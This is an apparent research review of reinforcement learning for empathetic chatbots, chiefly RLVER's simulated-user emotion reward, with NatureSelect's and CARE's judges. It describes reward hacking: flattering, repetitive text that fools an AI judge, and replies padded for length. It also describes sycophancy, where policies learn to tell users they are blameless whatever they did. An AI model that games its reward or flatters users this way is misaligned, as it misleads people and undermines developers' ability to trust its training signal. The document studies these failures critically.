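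Gemini 2.5 Pro produced most of the empathy preference data. It read conversations written by human annotators, inferred what the user was like and what they needed, and wrote five replies of graded quality. It then rewrote the weaker ones into an exemplary answer, which the researchers paired with the lower-scoring replies. They left replies rated 4 or 5 unrevised because Gemini often made them worse. As reference replies, they used ones Gemini had rated 3 out of 5, so the policy earned the empathy reward by beating an average answer.

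The researchers first prompted existing language models to judge human-likeness. The reward kept rising while the replies became stranger. One reply told the user, "you are the hero in my heart, you are the light in my eyes," dismissed conventional morality as rules made by people who didn't understand them, and ended by repeating "you" over and over. Gemini classified it as human with a confidence of 95 out of 100 and explained the repetition as a sign of overflowing emotion. The judge's instructions didn't ask for flattery and even warned against exaggerated emotion, but the policy learned to flatter because it raised the reward.

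NatureSelect then trained its own human-likeness judges on text written by people and by models. These judges were right about 90% of the time on an ordinary test set, where Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude had been right 42 to 51% of the time, about as good as guessing. One judge was given only the reply, and the other was also given the conversation. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the reply-only judge scored 90.6% and the other only 31.3%. But training with the reply-only judge led to severe reward hacking, because the policy learned to write natural-sounding sentences that ignored the logic of the conversation. The researchers had to use the judge that was also given the conversation. A fixed test set is a poor guide to how well a judge will work in training, because the policy keeps producing new kinds of text until it finds some that the judge gets wrong.

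### One number, or reasons first

NatureSelect compared two designs for the empathy judge by training both on the same preferences. A scalar reward model outputs a number for a reply, while a generative judge writes an analysis and then a verdict. The scalar model matched the labels on 98.0% of test pairs and the generative judge on 93.3%. With replies from an unfamiliar model, the figures were 78.3% and 69.0%. The generative judge's test was stricter because it had to pick the same reply when the two swapped places, but these results don't suggest that the scalar model would be the worse choice.

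It was much worse in training. Within a few steps, the policy's replies grew to the maximum length regardless of content, because the reward model had learned to reward length itself. The preferred replies in the data had tended to be longer.

The researchers tried two changes to the scalar model, which delayed the problem but did not eliminate it. Scoring each reply against a reference, instead of on its own, delayed it from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Using a simple win or loss as the reward, instead of the estimated probability of winning, also delayed it.

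With the generative judge, the reward rose steadily and there was no such collapse. This supports the idea that written reasons make a judge harder to exploit, but the stable run also used the human-likeness judge, which might have marked down long-winded replies. *Echo-N1* doesn't make clear whether the scalar runs used it too. The way the researchers trained the generative judge may also have helped. They gave the judge no reward for a wrong verdict, and a larger reward for a right verdict if its reasoning was sound. When they rewarded the verdict alone, the judge's reward quickly reached its maximum and its accuracy on new examples got worse.

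A judge's reasons also let a developer see what it is rewarding. In one example, a student preparing for an entrance exam says that all the memorizing is causing a breakdown. The first reply sympathizes and asks whether the student is still memorizing. The second calls the work "torture" and offers to find some instrumental music. The judge gives the first reply 3 points and the second 5, a score that its instructions describe as almost impossible. Its stated reasons are that the student wants the pain validated, doesn't want advice, and needs language as strong as the feeling. The judge inferred this from a single message and the student's personality type, without any confirmation from the student.

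The judge's instructions push in the same direction. They tell it to value "emotional resonance and acceptance" over steering the user towards an objective, and they list abandoning the connection among the faults that earn the lowest score. A reply suggesting that the woman wait a week before telling her sister not to come could therefore score lower than one that only shares her anger. A companion trained this way might also be slow to let a conversation end. Both points are inferences from the wording the judge applies.

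After training, Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 of 30 difficult simulated conversations, while the original Qwen model succeeded in none. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored these conversations, had also generated most of the preference data used in training.

### Rubrics that change during the conversation

A rubric is a compromise between a single score and free-form reasons. *Kardia-R1* (2025) scores replies on named qualities such as emotional grounding and contextual reasoning, so developers can see why a reply got its score. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) object in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed rubric rewards the same qualities at every turn, although someone may need comfort at first and practical help later.

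Their system, CARE, has one model write a new rubric before each reply. It assigns weights to three kinds of empathy: cognitive (understanding the situation), affective (recognizing the feeling) and proactive (helping the person move forward). It also writes specific criteria for each. A second model scores the reply on every criterion, and the reward is the weighted average. For a user with a leaking pipe and an unhelpful brother, the weights were 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45. One reply averaged 3.5, 2.5 and 3.5 on the three kinds, which gives

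0.30 × 3.5 + 0.25 × 2.5 + 0.45 × 3.5 = 3.25

If the affective and proactive weights had been swapped, the same reply would have scored 3.05. Its weak comforting counted for less because the user mainly needed a plumber.

Huang and colleagues took conversations with real users, had several language models reply from the same point, and asked three human annotators to choose between each pair of replies. This produced 2,800 pairs, each labelled by majority vote. The rubric writer earned a higher reward when its criteria favoured the reply that the majority had chosen.

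They then trained the same small policy with different rewards and tested it on SentientBench, where it talks with simulated users and can score up to 100. Without this training, it scored 9.14.

| Reward used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| A single number from a scalar reward model | 22.92 |
| Rubrics from a writer that hadn't learned from human preferences | 28.21 |
| Changing weights, fixed criteria | 41.62 |
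| Changing criteria, equal weights | 64.20 |
| Full CARE rubric | 91.41 |

Fifteen annotators with psychology backgrounds also compared CARE's replies with those of two systems trained on simulated users. Excluding ties, they chose CARE 51.5% of the time and each of the other two about 24%.

These gains are large for a judge that agrees with people only moderately well. On 166 new pairs, CARE's rubrics favoured the human choice 59.4% of the time and the other reply 29.1%, with ties on the rest. Rubrics from an untrained writer favoured the human choice 49.3% of the time. Other reward models reached 98% on machine-made labels. The tasks differ, but the large gap probably means that people's preferences are much less regular than a language model's.

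CARE's rubrics can reward disagreement. When a parent took a son's withdrawal as proof of having failed, the rubric put most weight on affective empathy, and a reply that challenged the self-blame got full marks on that criterion. Judges on another benchmark, EQBench3, also rated CARE's replies as less warm than those of the two comparison systems, but higher overall. These results are some evidence that an empathy reward doesn't always produce gushing replies. However, a kind reply would naturally dispute someone's self-criticism, which is easier than disputing their criticism of a sister.

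### Expressed and received empathy

Sharma and colleagues say that their classifier measures "expressed empathy", and the term fits what all these judges assess. A judge reading a transcript can check whether a reply names a feeling, fits what the person wrote, or asks a question instead of assuming the answer. Received empathy is whether the person felt understood, which the judge cannot check with that person. For example, the student might have found the word "torture" comforting or excessive.

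NatureSelect's researchers note that a reserved user may find a reply intrusive when a more expressive one would welcome it. They distrust outside annotators, who drift towards their own preferences, and users' own accounts, since users may say they like enthusiasm but want calm under stress. They therefore have the judge infer the user's needs from the conversation. The annotators who had worked on each conversation checked Gemini's analyses, which adds human judgment, but the finished judge has to infer those needs without their help.

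*PERM* draws on a psychological theory called the Empathy Cycle and scores a reply from the perspectives of the supporter, the seeker and a bystander. Over 70% of participants in its user study preferred the resulting model. But the seeker's score is still a prediction, as are the client's scores in ESCRAG-R1.

Results from Huang and colleagues suggest that a reply's written quality does not always match its effect on a listener, at least when the listener is simulated. They retested PERM and Kardia-R1 on the same base model with three different judges. On EQBench3, which uses role-play and transcript analysis, PERM beat the untrained model under all three. With the simulated users of SentientBench, it scored about the same as the untrained model under one judge, slightly better under another and worse under the third. Kardia-R1 beat the untrained model with the simulated users under every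 judge but fell well below it on EQBench3.

Replacing the judge with human readers solves only part of this problem. Clinical psychology students preferred PARTNER's edits, but the people who had posted on TalkLife never saw the edited replies.

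## RLVER: training on a simulated user's emotion score

RLVER replaces the empathy judge with a simulated user that responds to each of the model's replies. The simulated user's emotion score is the reward. Wang and colleagues at Tencent used this reward to raise a small open model's score from 13.3 to 79.2 on a 100-point benchmark, close to the best commercial models they tested. They released RLVER as a preprint in July 2025 and published it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The abstract of the ICLR version reports the same result and main findings.

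RLVER's simulated user, SAGE, was introduced earlier in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built it to evaluate chatbots, and most of them also worked on RLVER.

### How SAGE creates a simulated user

Each simulated user in SAGE has a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden wish. A language model writes the persona from random seeds (personality keywords, an age and three sentences the character might say to friends) and adds a name, a job, habits, hobbies and a way of speaking. The example in the prompt is a 28-year-old vocal teacher who loves the gym and is too impatient for classic novels.

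The model then writes the background, which covers what happened and when, who is in conflict with whom, and what the character has already tried. It also specifies in advance which kinds of reply will raise the character's emotion and which will lower it, based on one of eight hidden wishes. If the woman whose sister forgot her birthday wants to hear that she is not at fault, her background might specify that agreement raises her emotion and questions about her sister's side lower it. The policy has no access to this background. Every character's stated goal is a heart-to-heart talk that satisfies them emotionally.

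### One turn with the woman and her sister

To see how the prompts work, suppose the woman's hidden wish is for help reflecting on her own part in the quarrel, and her emotion score is 50. The policy writes, "That must hurt, especially when it isn't the first time."

The software first asks the simulator to analyse the character's feelings. The prompt contains the persona, the script, the conversation so far and the current score, and the simulator has to fill in five entries:

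| Entry | What the simulator might write |
|---|---|
| What the reply is trying to express | Sympathy, and recognition that this has happened before |
| Whether it fits the character's purpose and hidden wish | Partly. It names the hurt but doesn't help her reflect |
| What the character is thinking | "At least someone gets it. But was I fair to her?" |
| How the character feels about the reply | Understood, though still unsettled |
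| Change in emotion, from −10 to 10 | +4 |

The software adds the change to the old score, which gives 54, and looks up the band for that score. From 40 to 70, the character has no strong feelings, and from 10 to 40 it responds rather negatively. The character leaves the conversation if its score gets very low, and thanks the chatbot and says goodbye if it reaches 100.

The simulator then plays the character, using a second prompt that contains the first four entries and the band. It works out the attitude, aim, tone and content of its next message before writing it. The message may hint at what the character needs but must not reveal the hidden wish. The woman might answer, "It does. I keep wondering if I made too big a deal of it last year." This gives the policy a clue for the next turn.

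The prompts define emotion as a combination of mood and involvement, which reflects whether the character "enjoys and is engaged in the current dialogue". Liu and colleagues instead define effective support as support that reduces the person's distress about the problem. The woman could enjoy a conversation that leaves her just as upset with her sister, or dislike one that eventually helps her. However, the score gives the policy little incentive to keep her talking, because the conversation ends as soon as her score reaches 100.

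### Evidence that the score means something

Wang and colleagues defend the score partly by citing its correlation with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about how well a helper understands and respects a client. Zhang and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.82. In their study, the language model DeepSeek-V3 played the simulated users, wrote their private thoughts, and then rated those thoughts against 12 statements from the questionnaire. The correlation therefore shows that the model's scores are consistent with the thoughts it wrote, but it provides little evidence about real people.

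In a smaller check, four human annotators looked at 100 moments from conversations, with the same information the simulator had, and judged whether the emotion score should go up or down. On average they agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time and with one another 78.5% of the time. So the simulator usually moves the score in the direction a human reader would expect. But the annotators didn't judge how far it should move, and the reward also depends on the size of each change. Like PPDPP's annotators, they were judging an invented character, and this one came with a script that already described its reactions.

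Scores also depend on which model plays the user. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o, the tested chatbots' average score rose from 46.5 to 64.8. GPT-4o raised its score for superficial reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3 lowered its score for comfort that didn't engage with the causes of the problem. The ranking of the chatbots changed much less, with rank correlations of at least 0.84 between simulators. A score of 79.2 on this benchmark is therefore best read relative to other models' scores with DeepSeek-V3 as the user.

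### The training setup

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters and no special training in emotional support. They wrote 500 scenarios for training and another 100 for testing. DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both, so the test measures how well the trained model handles new characters played by the simulator it trained with.

The reward is

reward = final emotion score / 100

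so a conversation that ends at 63 earns 0.63. In their description of the method, Wang and colleagues also mention a reward for each turn, equal to the emotion score at that point. Their account of the experiments has only the final reward, and later researchers who retrained models in this environment used the final score too.

A conversation ends early if the character says goodbye or the score falls to zero. Otherwise it runs to a turn limit, which is 10 in the preprint's main text and 8 in its appendix. The difference matters a little because the score can rise by at most 10 points per turn, so with eight turns a character who starts below 20 can't reach 100.

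The policy is told that it is chatting with a friend and that its goal is to improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. Its instructions include nothing about honesty or solving the friend's problem. Wang and colleagues trained four versions, using PPO or GRPO, each with and without a written thinking step. Before each reply, the thinking versions must write their reasoning about how to respond, enclosed in special markers, and they get no reward if they break this format.

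PPO ran one conversation per scenario, while GRPO ran four so that it could compare them. If the stated batch size of 32 counts scenarios, GRPO trained on 128 conversations at each step and PPO on 32, so comparing their results doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of more training conversations.

### Results on the benchmark and beyond it

The table gives the average final score on the 100 test scenarios, the share of conversations that reached 100 (success), and the share that ended below 10 (failure). The last column is the average score in a separate test with chit-chat.

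| Model | Score | Success | Failure | Chit-chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO without thinking | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO with thinking | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO without thinking | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO with thinking | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 79.9 | 51% | 4% | 80.9 |
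| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 55% | 4% | 83.3 |

All four versions improved substantially. About three in four conversations ended with the simulated user's emotion score close to zero before training, compared with fewer than one in ten after PPO with thinking. The 49 conversations that counted as neither successes nor failures must have ended with an average score of about 75, so most of the simulated users were fairly content even when they didn't reach 100.

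The model trained using PPO with thinking nearly matched GPT-4o's average score, but it had fewer complete successes and more than twice as many failures. The comparison also favours the trained model, because it had trained on hundreds of characters played by the same simulator and GPT-4o presumably had not.

The chit-chat results suggest that part of the gain is specific to the training task. The simulated users in this test come from the same framework but have other goals for the conversation, such as chatting about their interests. PPO with thinking gained 24.3 points on chit-chat, compared with 65.9 on emotional support, and finished almost 19 points behind GPT-4o. It still failed in 30% of the chit-chat conversations, and GRPO with thinking failed in 42%.

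The policy lost little of its general ability:

| Model | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.8 | 26.7 | 70.4 |
| PPO without thinking | 76.2 | 33.3 | 72.3 |
| PPO with thinking | 76.6 | 28.0 | 68.6 |
| GRPO without thinking | 77.4 | 30.0 | 72.1 |
| GRPO with thinking | 75.2 | 29.3 | 69.7 |

For PPO with thinking, the drop in math is six problems out of 500, and the drop in instruction following is about nine prompts out of roughly 500. Changes this small could easily be noise. The results show that training on conversations about feelings needn't damage unrelated skills. But a math test has no upset user who would prefer a different answer, so it can't measure whether the policy became more reluctant to contradict people.

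### What the thinking step changed

Thinking raised the benchmark score by 17.5 points under PPO and by 3.7 under GRPO. Wang and colleagues report that models trained without thinking tended to settle on safe, generic replies such as "I'm here for you" or "You're not alone". The use of a single final reward may explain this, since a phrase that fits almost any conversation rarely does much harm, and the policy can earn a moderate reward without tailoring its replies to the person. Writing about the person first may make a more specific reply more likely.

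Wang and colleagues also had a language model rate the policies from 1 to 5 on several skills. PPO with thinking did best at depth of empathy (3.56) and at insight into the user's central problem (3.44). PPO without thinking did best at suggesting solutions (3.77), and they conclude that it made up for its weaker understanding by offering practical help. Its score for solutions is hard to reconcile with the description of generic replies, since the rating scale gives high marks only to solutions that suit the user's situation. Both could be true of different conversations, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often the generic phrases occurred.

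Their sample conversations show the contrast more clearly. A simulated user has proposed an idea at a meeting, and the boss has said that it lacks depth. The user secretly wants sincere praise and to feel that someone is on their side. The model trained without thinking suggests writing the idea up and going over it together that evening. The user replies that hearing that someone believes in them would feel even better, but the model proposes polishing the document and pitching the idea again. It gives some direct encouragement two replies later.

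The model trained with thinking infers the user's wish from a vaguer hint. When the user admits they still lack confidence, the model writes in its reasoning that they need affirmation, then praises their courage and professional judgement at length. It also tells the user "You are not alone in this", which is almost identical to a phrase that Wang and colleagues call generic. The two conversations differ mainly in how quickly the model identifies what the user wants to hear.

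The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of thinking, because the two sets of instructions differ in other ways. The version without thinking also tells the policy to be brief, use interjections and not worry much about grammar, while the thinking version tells it to consider emotionally intelligent strategies. Some of the 17.5 points could come from these differences.

### PPO, GRPO and three figures for one model

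Wang and colleagues conclude that GRPO is more stable, while PPO can reach higher peak performance. The main results are consistent with this. Without thinking, GRPO scored 6.6 points higher than PPO, but with thinking, PPO scored 7.2 points higher. PPO without thinking also had what they call a "catastrophic collapse" during training, which didn't happen to PPO with thinking.

The claim about the ceiling rests largely on the score of 72.0 for GRPO with thinking, but the preprint gives two other scores for the same model. One is 83.8, in a section on how scores changed during training. The researchers used only 30 of the 100 scenarios for that test, which could explain the difference. However, the ranking is also reversed on those 30, with GRPO with thinking scoring higher than PPO with thinking, which reached 79.7.

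The other figure, 77.7, appears in a discussion of the models' conversational style. It is given beside PPO's 79.2 as though both came from the main test, and the preprint doesn't explain why it differs from 72.0. If 77.7 is correct, PPO's lead shrinks to 1.5 points, and the benefit of thinking under GRPO grows from 3.7 points to 9.4.

The preprint reports one score per version, without a range from repeated training runs. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* retrained the same base model in RLVER's environment, and the model's scores on a 100-point test of emotional intelligence varied by about 4 points either way depending on the random seed. Although RLVER's scores come from a different test, this variation is a reason for caution about small gaps between them. The jump from 13.3 is far too large to be due to the random seed, but the ranking of PPO and GRPO might be.

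### Reward hacking and the length of replies

Wang and colleagues argue that their reward resists hacking because the simulator gives reasons for each change in its score, unlike an opaque learned reward model, and because a varied population of users prevents the policy from exploiting one shared preference. The written reasons do help developers, who can look up why a strange reply earned +10. But DeepSeek-V3 is itself a neural network with learned preferences, and a policy can exploit those preferences even when the reasons are readable. The judge in NatureSelect's experiments also gave reasons when it mistook repetitive flattery for human writing.

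Their main evidence concerns length, because NatureSelect's policy had learned to raise its reward by writing longer replies when a scalar model supplied that reward. In RLVER, PPO with thinking at first produced less text than PPO without thinking, and its output grew only after its emotion score was the higher of the two. GRPO with thinking produced less text than GRPO without thinking for most of training. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy did not earn its score through verbosity.

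This is reasonable evidence that length wasn't the main cause of the gains, especially since the thinking versions wrote less even though only the other versions were told to be brief. But Wang and colleagues also added training objectives that they say help control verbosity, so training on the emotion reward alone might have had different results. Also, Tencent later released a model as GRPO with thinking, and *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* had to exclude it from its tests on English Reddit posts because 18 to 22% of its replies broke off before the end. The cause could be long-winded reasoning or an unfamiliar task.

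Length is only one possible shortcut to a higher score. A model could also praise the user without grounds, and counting words wouldn't detect this because praise can be short. In the sample conversations about the meeting, the user never says what the idea was. The model trained with thinking still describes the user's behaviour as "leadership, whether people recognize it right away or not", and the other model calls the idea "solid" and "really sharp stuff" before it has seen the document it asked for. The boss may have been right that the idea lacked depth, but neither model tries to find out. Since this user's hidden wish was for praise, a simulator that follows its instructions should raise the score for both replies.

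The simulator doesn't reward every kind of agreement, though. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026), which proposes a competing training method, includes a conversation in which a policy trained with RLVER endorses a simulated user's hostile view of a conflict. The user becomes angrier and the emotion score falls to 10, while the untrained model, which only repeats general relationship advice, ends at 45. The competing method reaches 98 by acknowledging the user's effort on some creative work before encouraging reflection. The example shows that a policy can learn to agree with people even in conversations where the simulator penalizes agreement, but the researchers chose it to showcase their own method, so it doesn't establish how often RLVER leads to this mistake.

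## What RLVER's emotion score pays for

The same reply can earn RLVER's policy a high or low reward, depending on the simulated user's hidden wish. Wang and colleagues built their scenarios around eight such wishes, and an appendix to the preprint gives the counts.

| What the simulated user wants | Training scenarios | Test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that they are not at fault | 66 | 11 |
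| Guidance in reflecting on themselves, so that they can grow | 66 | 13 |
| A critical analysis of the problems behind the incident | 66 | 12 |
| Deep empathy instead of simple comfort | 64 | 13 |
| Someone who listens while they pour out their feelings | 63 | 12 |
| An analysis of why other people acted as they did | 60 | 11 |
| Advice that really helps with the difficulty | 58 | 15 |
| Sincere praise for specific things they did | 57 | 13 |

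Half of the 500 training scenarios call for self-reflection, critical analysis, an explanation of other people's reasons, or advice. A policy that agreed with everything would probably do badly in many of them. In the other half, the user wants an emotional response, but a policy can listen to someone or empathize with them without taking their side. In about a quarter of all 500 scenarios, the user wants approval of their conduct, either to hear that they are not at fault (66 scenarios) or to be praised (57).

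The wishes don't specify whether the approval is deserved. The first begins "You believe you bear no responsibility or fault", and that belief could be true or false. The instructions for writing the background don't require deciding who was in the right.

Meeting the hidden wish seems to matter for the score. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 was poor at helping people express their feelings. It averaged 57.1 with the simulated users who wanted to be heard, compared with 62.7 overall, though only 12 of the test scenarios had that wish. But the prompts steer every character somewhat towards emotional satisfaction. The model that writes the background has instructions to make the character put the hidden wish ahead of "seeking specific advice", which is awkward for the 58 characters whose hidden wish is to get advice.

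### When the user is in the wrong

Suppose the woman whose sister forgot her birthday had earlier told their parents that her sister was pregnant, though her sister had asked her to keep it secret. Her sister then stopped answering her messages and let the birthday pass. The woman believes she did nothing wrong, and her hidden wish is for someone to agree, so agreement raises her emotion score and criticism lowers it.

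A few turns into the conversation she mentions the secret: "I only told them a week early. They'd have found out anyway." Under GRPO the policy has four conversations with her, and each time it answers differently. With invented but plausible rewards, the advantages would be:

| The policy's answer | Final reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "You did nothing wrong. She's punishing you for being happy for her." | 1.00 | +1.37 |
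| "It must be lonely, being shut out like this." | 0.70 | +0.34 |
| "You were happy for her. Could she be hurt that you told them first?" | 0.50 | −0.34 |
| "You broke a promise, so you should apologize." | 0.20 | −1.37 |

Training would most strongly reinforce telling her that she did nothing wrong. It would also slightly favour acknowledging her loneliness, which is honest and takes no side. The tactful question about her sister would become less likely, although it might do the most to get them talking again.

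If the woman's hidden wish were instead for help reflecting on her own part, the tactful question could earn the highest reward, and "You did nothing wrong" might disappoint her. The secret, the broken promise and the silence would all be the same. Since the training set has 66 scenarios with each of these wishes, training gives the policy an incentive to learn from a user's hints which wish she has. It gives no comparable incentive to work out who was at fault, because fault affects the reward only if the character's script makes it matter.

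*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) mentions endorsing people's actions in personal conflicts as one way researchers have measured sycophancy. Its own experiments separate agreement from warmth by comparing two AIs with identical instructions about tone and style, one designed to agree and the other to stay impartial. RLVER's reward does not separate the two, so its scores would not show whether a policy scores higher by being warm or by taking the user's side.

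### What the policy learned to do more often

Wang and colleagues tracked which support strategies the policy used during training. DeepSeek-V3, which also played the users, labelled the strategies in each reply. They report how often each strategy appeared and its "contribution", the average change in the user's emotion after replies that contained it.

Praise became much more frequent, as did the strategies that Wang and colleagues call deep empathy. Deep empathy rose from 0.8 to 6.53 in PPO with thinking but reached only 2.1 in PPO without thinking. Advice stayed below 1.1 in every version, and problem analysis was also rare. Wang and colleagues describe the measure as a proportion of turns, but a proportion can't be greater than 1. If 6.53 is a percentage, deep empathy appeared in only about one turn in fifteen even at the end. If it is a count per conversation, deep empathy appeared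 in most turns. Deep empathy increased under either reading, but it's unclear how much the increase matters in practice.

Almost every strategy, including the empathetic ones, contributed negatively at the start. Deep empathy ended at +4.09 in PPO with thinking, and advice rose from about −4.0 to a positive value. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reward moves the model "from shallow solutions to genuine empathy". They describe advice and analysis as low-effort shortcuts that the reward stops the model from exploiting.

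That description fits poorly with the list of wishes. In 184 of the 500 training scenarios, the user wants advice, an analysis of the problem or an explanation of other people's behaviour, so providing these is hardly a shortcut. If the policy had learned to serve all eight wishes equally well, we would expect at least some growth in advice and analysis.

One possible reason is that good advice is harder to give. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the models they tested did well at praise and affirmation but struggled to offer effective solutions. A small model would lose emotion points by giving poor advice and could gain more by praising people. Another possible explanation, more favourable to Wang and colleagues, is that the policy learned to offer advice only to people who wanted it, which would keep advice rare while making its contribution positive.

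We can't tell from the contributions which of these explanations is right, because a reply often contains several strategies. If the policy praises someone, gives a suggestion and raises their emotion score by 6 points, both strategies get credit for all 6. If the policy's replies improved in general, the contribution of every strategy in them would also rise.

### What counts as deep empathy

The deep empathy group includes four behaviors: restating the person's problem, recognizing what they want without being told, telling a story of one's own, and "self-disclosure that provides agreement with the client's view". The labelling instructions give an example of the last: "If it were me, I would probably explode on the spot!" Someone about to send an angry message could easily hear that as approval.

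Emotional venting, which also became more frequent, has a similar problem. One example reply calls an event "malicious destruction" and explicitly rules out an accident. Such a reply makes a claim about another person's motives, but the label records only that the policy helped the user vent. Wang and colleagues report results only for whole groups, so we can't tell how much of the growth in deep empathy came from understanding people better and how much from agreeing with them.

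The five groups also cover only 11 of the 24 strategies that Zhang and colleagues defined. General advice is missing, so the finding that advice stayed rare applies only to advice tailored to the user's situation. Comforting words and promises of support are missing too, so the curves can't show whether the policy came to rely on lines such as "You are not alone". Disagreeing with the user isn't one of the 24 strategies. The closest are questions meant to make the user reconsider, such as how they would see someone if there had been no quarrel, but the curves leave out all questions.

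For another measure, a language model reads a summary of each model's character and a count of its strategies, then places the model on a scale from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy). In its instructions, the empathy end means that the AI "prioritizes emotional validation", and the solution end means that it prioritizes practical solutions. Every version started well on the solution side. PPO with thinking reached +4.08 and GRPO with thinking reached +3.92.

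So the shift to empathy that Wang and colleagues report is, by their definition, a shift towards validation. That validation could consist entirely of replies like "That must hurt", which would be no cause for concern. But a model that had learned to tell people they were right would also move towards empathy on this scale.

### A simulated user who is harder to please

In RLVER, a reply can earn reward without addressing the simulated user's hidden wish. Wang and colleagues say that their standard simulated user "may respond positively to general encouragement or support." They built a stricter version to see whether more demanding users would produce a better model. This version must never reveal its wish, and it responds well only when the policy addresses that wish explicitly.

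The standard and strict simulated users received identical conversations, including the final reply. The standard user's emotion score rose after 52.4% of these replies and the strict user's after 33.1%. The strict user was also more reserved. DeepSeek-R1 rated how fully each user's messages expressed its private thoughts and needs, giving the strict user 63.6% and the standard user 78.6%.

Removing the reward for generic encouragement sounds like an improvement. But when Wang and colleagues trained new models with PPO against the strict user, the results were worse on both tests:

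| Training | Score with standard users | Score with strict users |
|---|---|---|
| Standard user, with thinking | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Strict user, with thinking | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Standard user, without thinking | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Strict user, without thinking | 19.8 | 25.9 |

The models trained on strict users did worse even when tested with strict users. Wang and colleagues suggest that a demanding, reserved user gives too little feedback while the policy is still exploring. This is plausible, because the untrained model failed in 76% of conversations even with standard users. If nearly every conversation with a strict user ends with a score near zero, the policy has few successes to learn from. The thinking model trained on strict users also got worse at suggesting solutions, perhaps because most of its conversations never reached a point where advice would be welcome.

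However, the experiment changed two things at once. The strict user was harder to please and gave fewer hints, and a policy can't address a wish it can't infer. A user who was open about their feelings but unmoved by generic encouragement might have trained the model better. Starting with lenient users and gradually making them stricter might also have helped, but each model trained with only one of the two types of user.

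The best model's score fell by about 20 points with strict users, which gives some idea of how much it depended on easy ones. The score fell partly because general encouragement no longer worked and partly because the model had fewer clues. It still did much better than the models trained on strict users, which suggests that it had learned to do more than offer all-purpose comfort.

A stricter simulated user would not make the policy more honest, though. If the woman who told her sister's secret wants to hear that she isn't at fault, a stricter simulator that responds only to that wish would give "It must be lonely" a lower score and reserve high scores for explicit agreement that she isn't at fault.

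### Who filled in the relationship questionnaire

Unless the emotion score measures more than how well a reply fits the character's script, it can't show that the policy learned genuine empathy. The main evidence that it measures more is its correlation with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, but DeepSeek-V3 filled in that questionnaire, not people.

The model based its questionnaire answers on two entries from the simulator's analysis of each reply. The simulator writes these entries just before it decides how much to change the emotion score, so the questionnaire and the score should agree. The researchers averaged three rounds of ratings, which reduces random variation but doesn't remove any bias the model brings to both tasks.

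Zhang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.79 with ratings of natural flow, attentiveness and depth of connection. This is a better check because DeepSeek-V3 made these ratings from the dialogue, without the private thoughts. But the rater is still the same model, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the criteria.

People checked only the direction of the emotion changes and the simulator's reasoning, which they judged reasonable 89.5% of the time. But they could see the hidden wish. An annotator who knew that the woman wanted to hear she was not at fault would correctly predict that "You did nothing wrong" would please her, but this agreement would not show whether the reply was good for her.

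The questionnaire could have been more useful if real people had answered it after talking to the models. Its statements cover whether the other person understands me, values me, tells me their true thoughts, and feels the same towards me whether the thoughts I express are good or bad. A friend could do well on all of these and still tell the woman that she broke a promise. Real people's answers might therefore have shown whether a chatbot can disagree with someone and still leave them feeling valued.

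### Does this reward teach reflexive validation?

Training makes the policy more likely to do whatever pleases the simulated user. In about a quarter of the scenarios, that means approving of what the user did, and the reward includes no check on whether the user deserves approval. Wang and colleagues can fairly answer that half of the users want to think or get advice. This rules out the crude version of the argument, that the policy simply learns to agree with everyone.

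A better version depends on the policy's uncertainty. It can't see the wish, so early in a conversation it has to guess, and validation may be the safest guess. Suppose that a validating reply earns 6 emotion points from the 123 users who want approval and 3 from the 127 who want empathy or a listener, but loses 2 with the 250 who want reflection, analysis or advice. Its average is

(123 × 6 + 127 × 3 − 250 × 2) / 500 = +1.24

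Suppose also that a challenging reply loses 6 points with the first group and 3 with the second but gains 4 with the last, for an average of −0.24. Validation is then the better guess, even though only a quarter of the users asked for approval. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how many points validation loses with users who wanted something else. If it lost more than about 4.5 points with them, it would lose points on average. But a small loss is plausible for a simulator that often responds well to general encouragement.

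The same numbers also support Wang and colleagues. A policy that could tell the users apart and give each one the better reply would average +4.24, far more than a policy that validated everybody, so the strongest incentive is to work out what the person wants. This fits their finding that the thinking models were better at identifying users' central needs, and could also explain why advice was rare but eventually well received.

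However, working out what someone wants is different from judging whether they should get it. Suppose the policy correctly infers that the woman wants to be cleared of blame, and clears her. By Wang and colleagues' measures, it has shown insight and deep empathy. It has also validated her reflexively, affirming her conduct whether or not she merits it. The policy's instructions, to improve a friend's mood or bring the two of them closer, don't discourage this. The instructions for the commercial models in the same benchmark also mention "providing the help they need".

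Many real people would like a little undeserved approval when they are upset, but it can be dangerous. *Position* describes reports of serious cases in which users told a chatbot they were frightened by what they were experiencing and it kept affirming their interpretation. Relatives who read the conversations said the users had come to treat ordinary supportive language as part of the evidence for their beliefs. These users were not talking to RLVER's policy, and most quarrels between sisters carry no such danger. But the cases show that the person receiving support may not separate reassurance from endorsement either.

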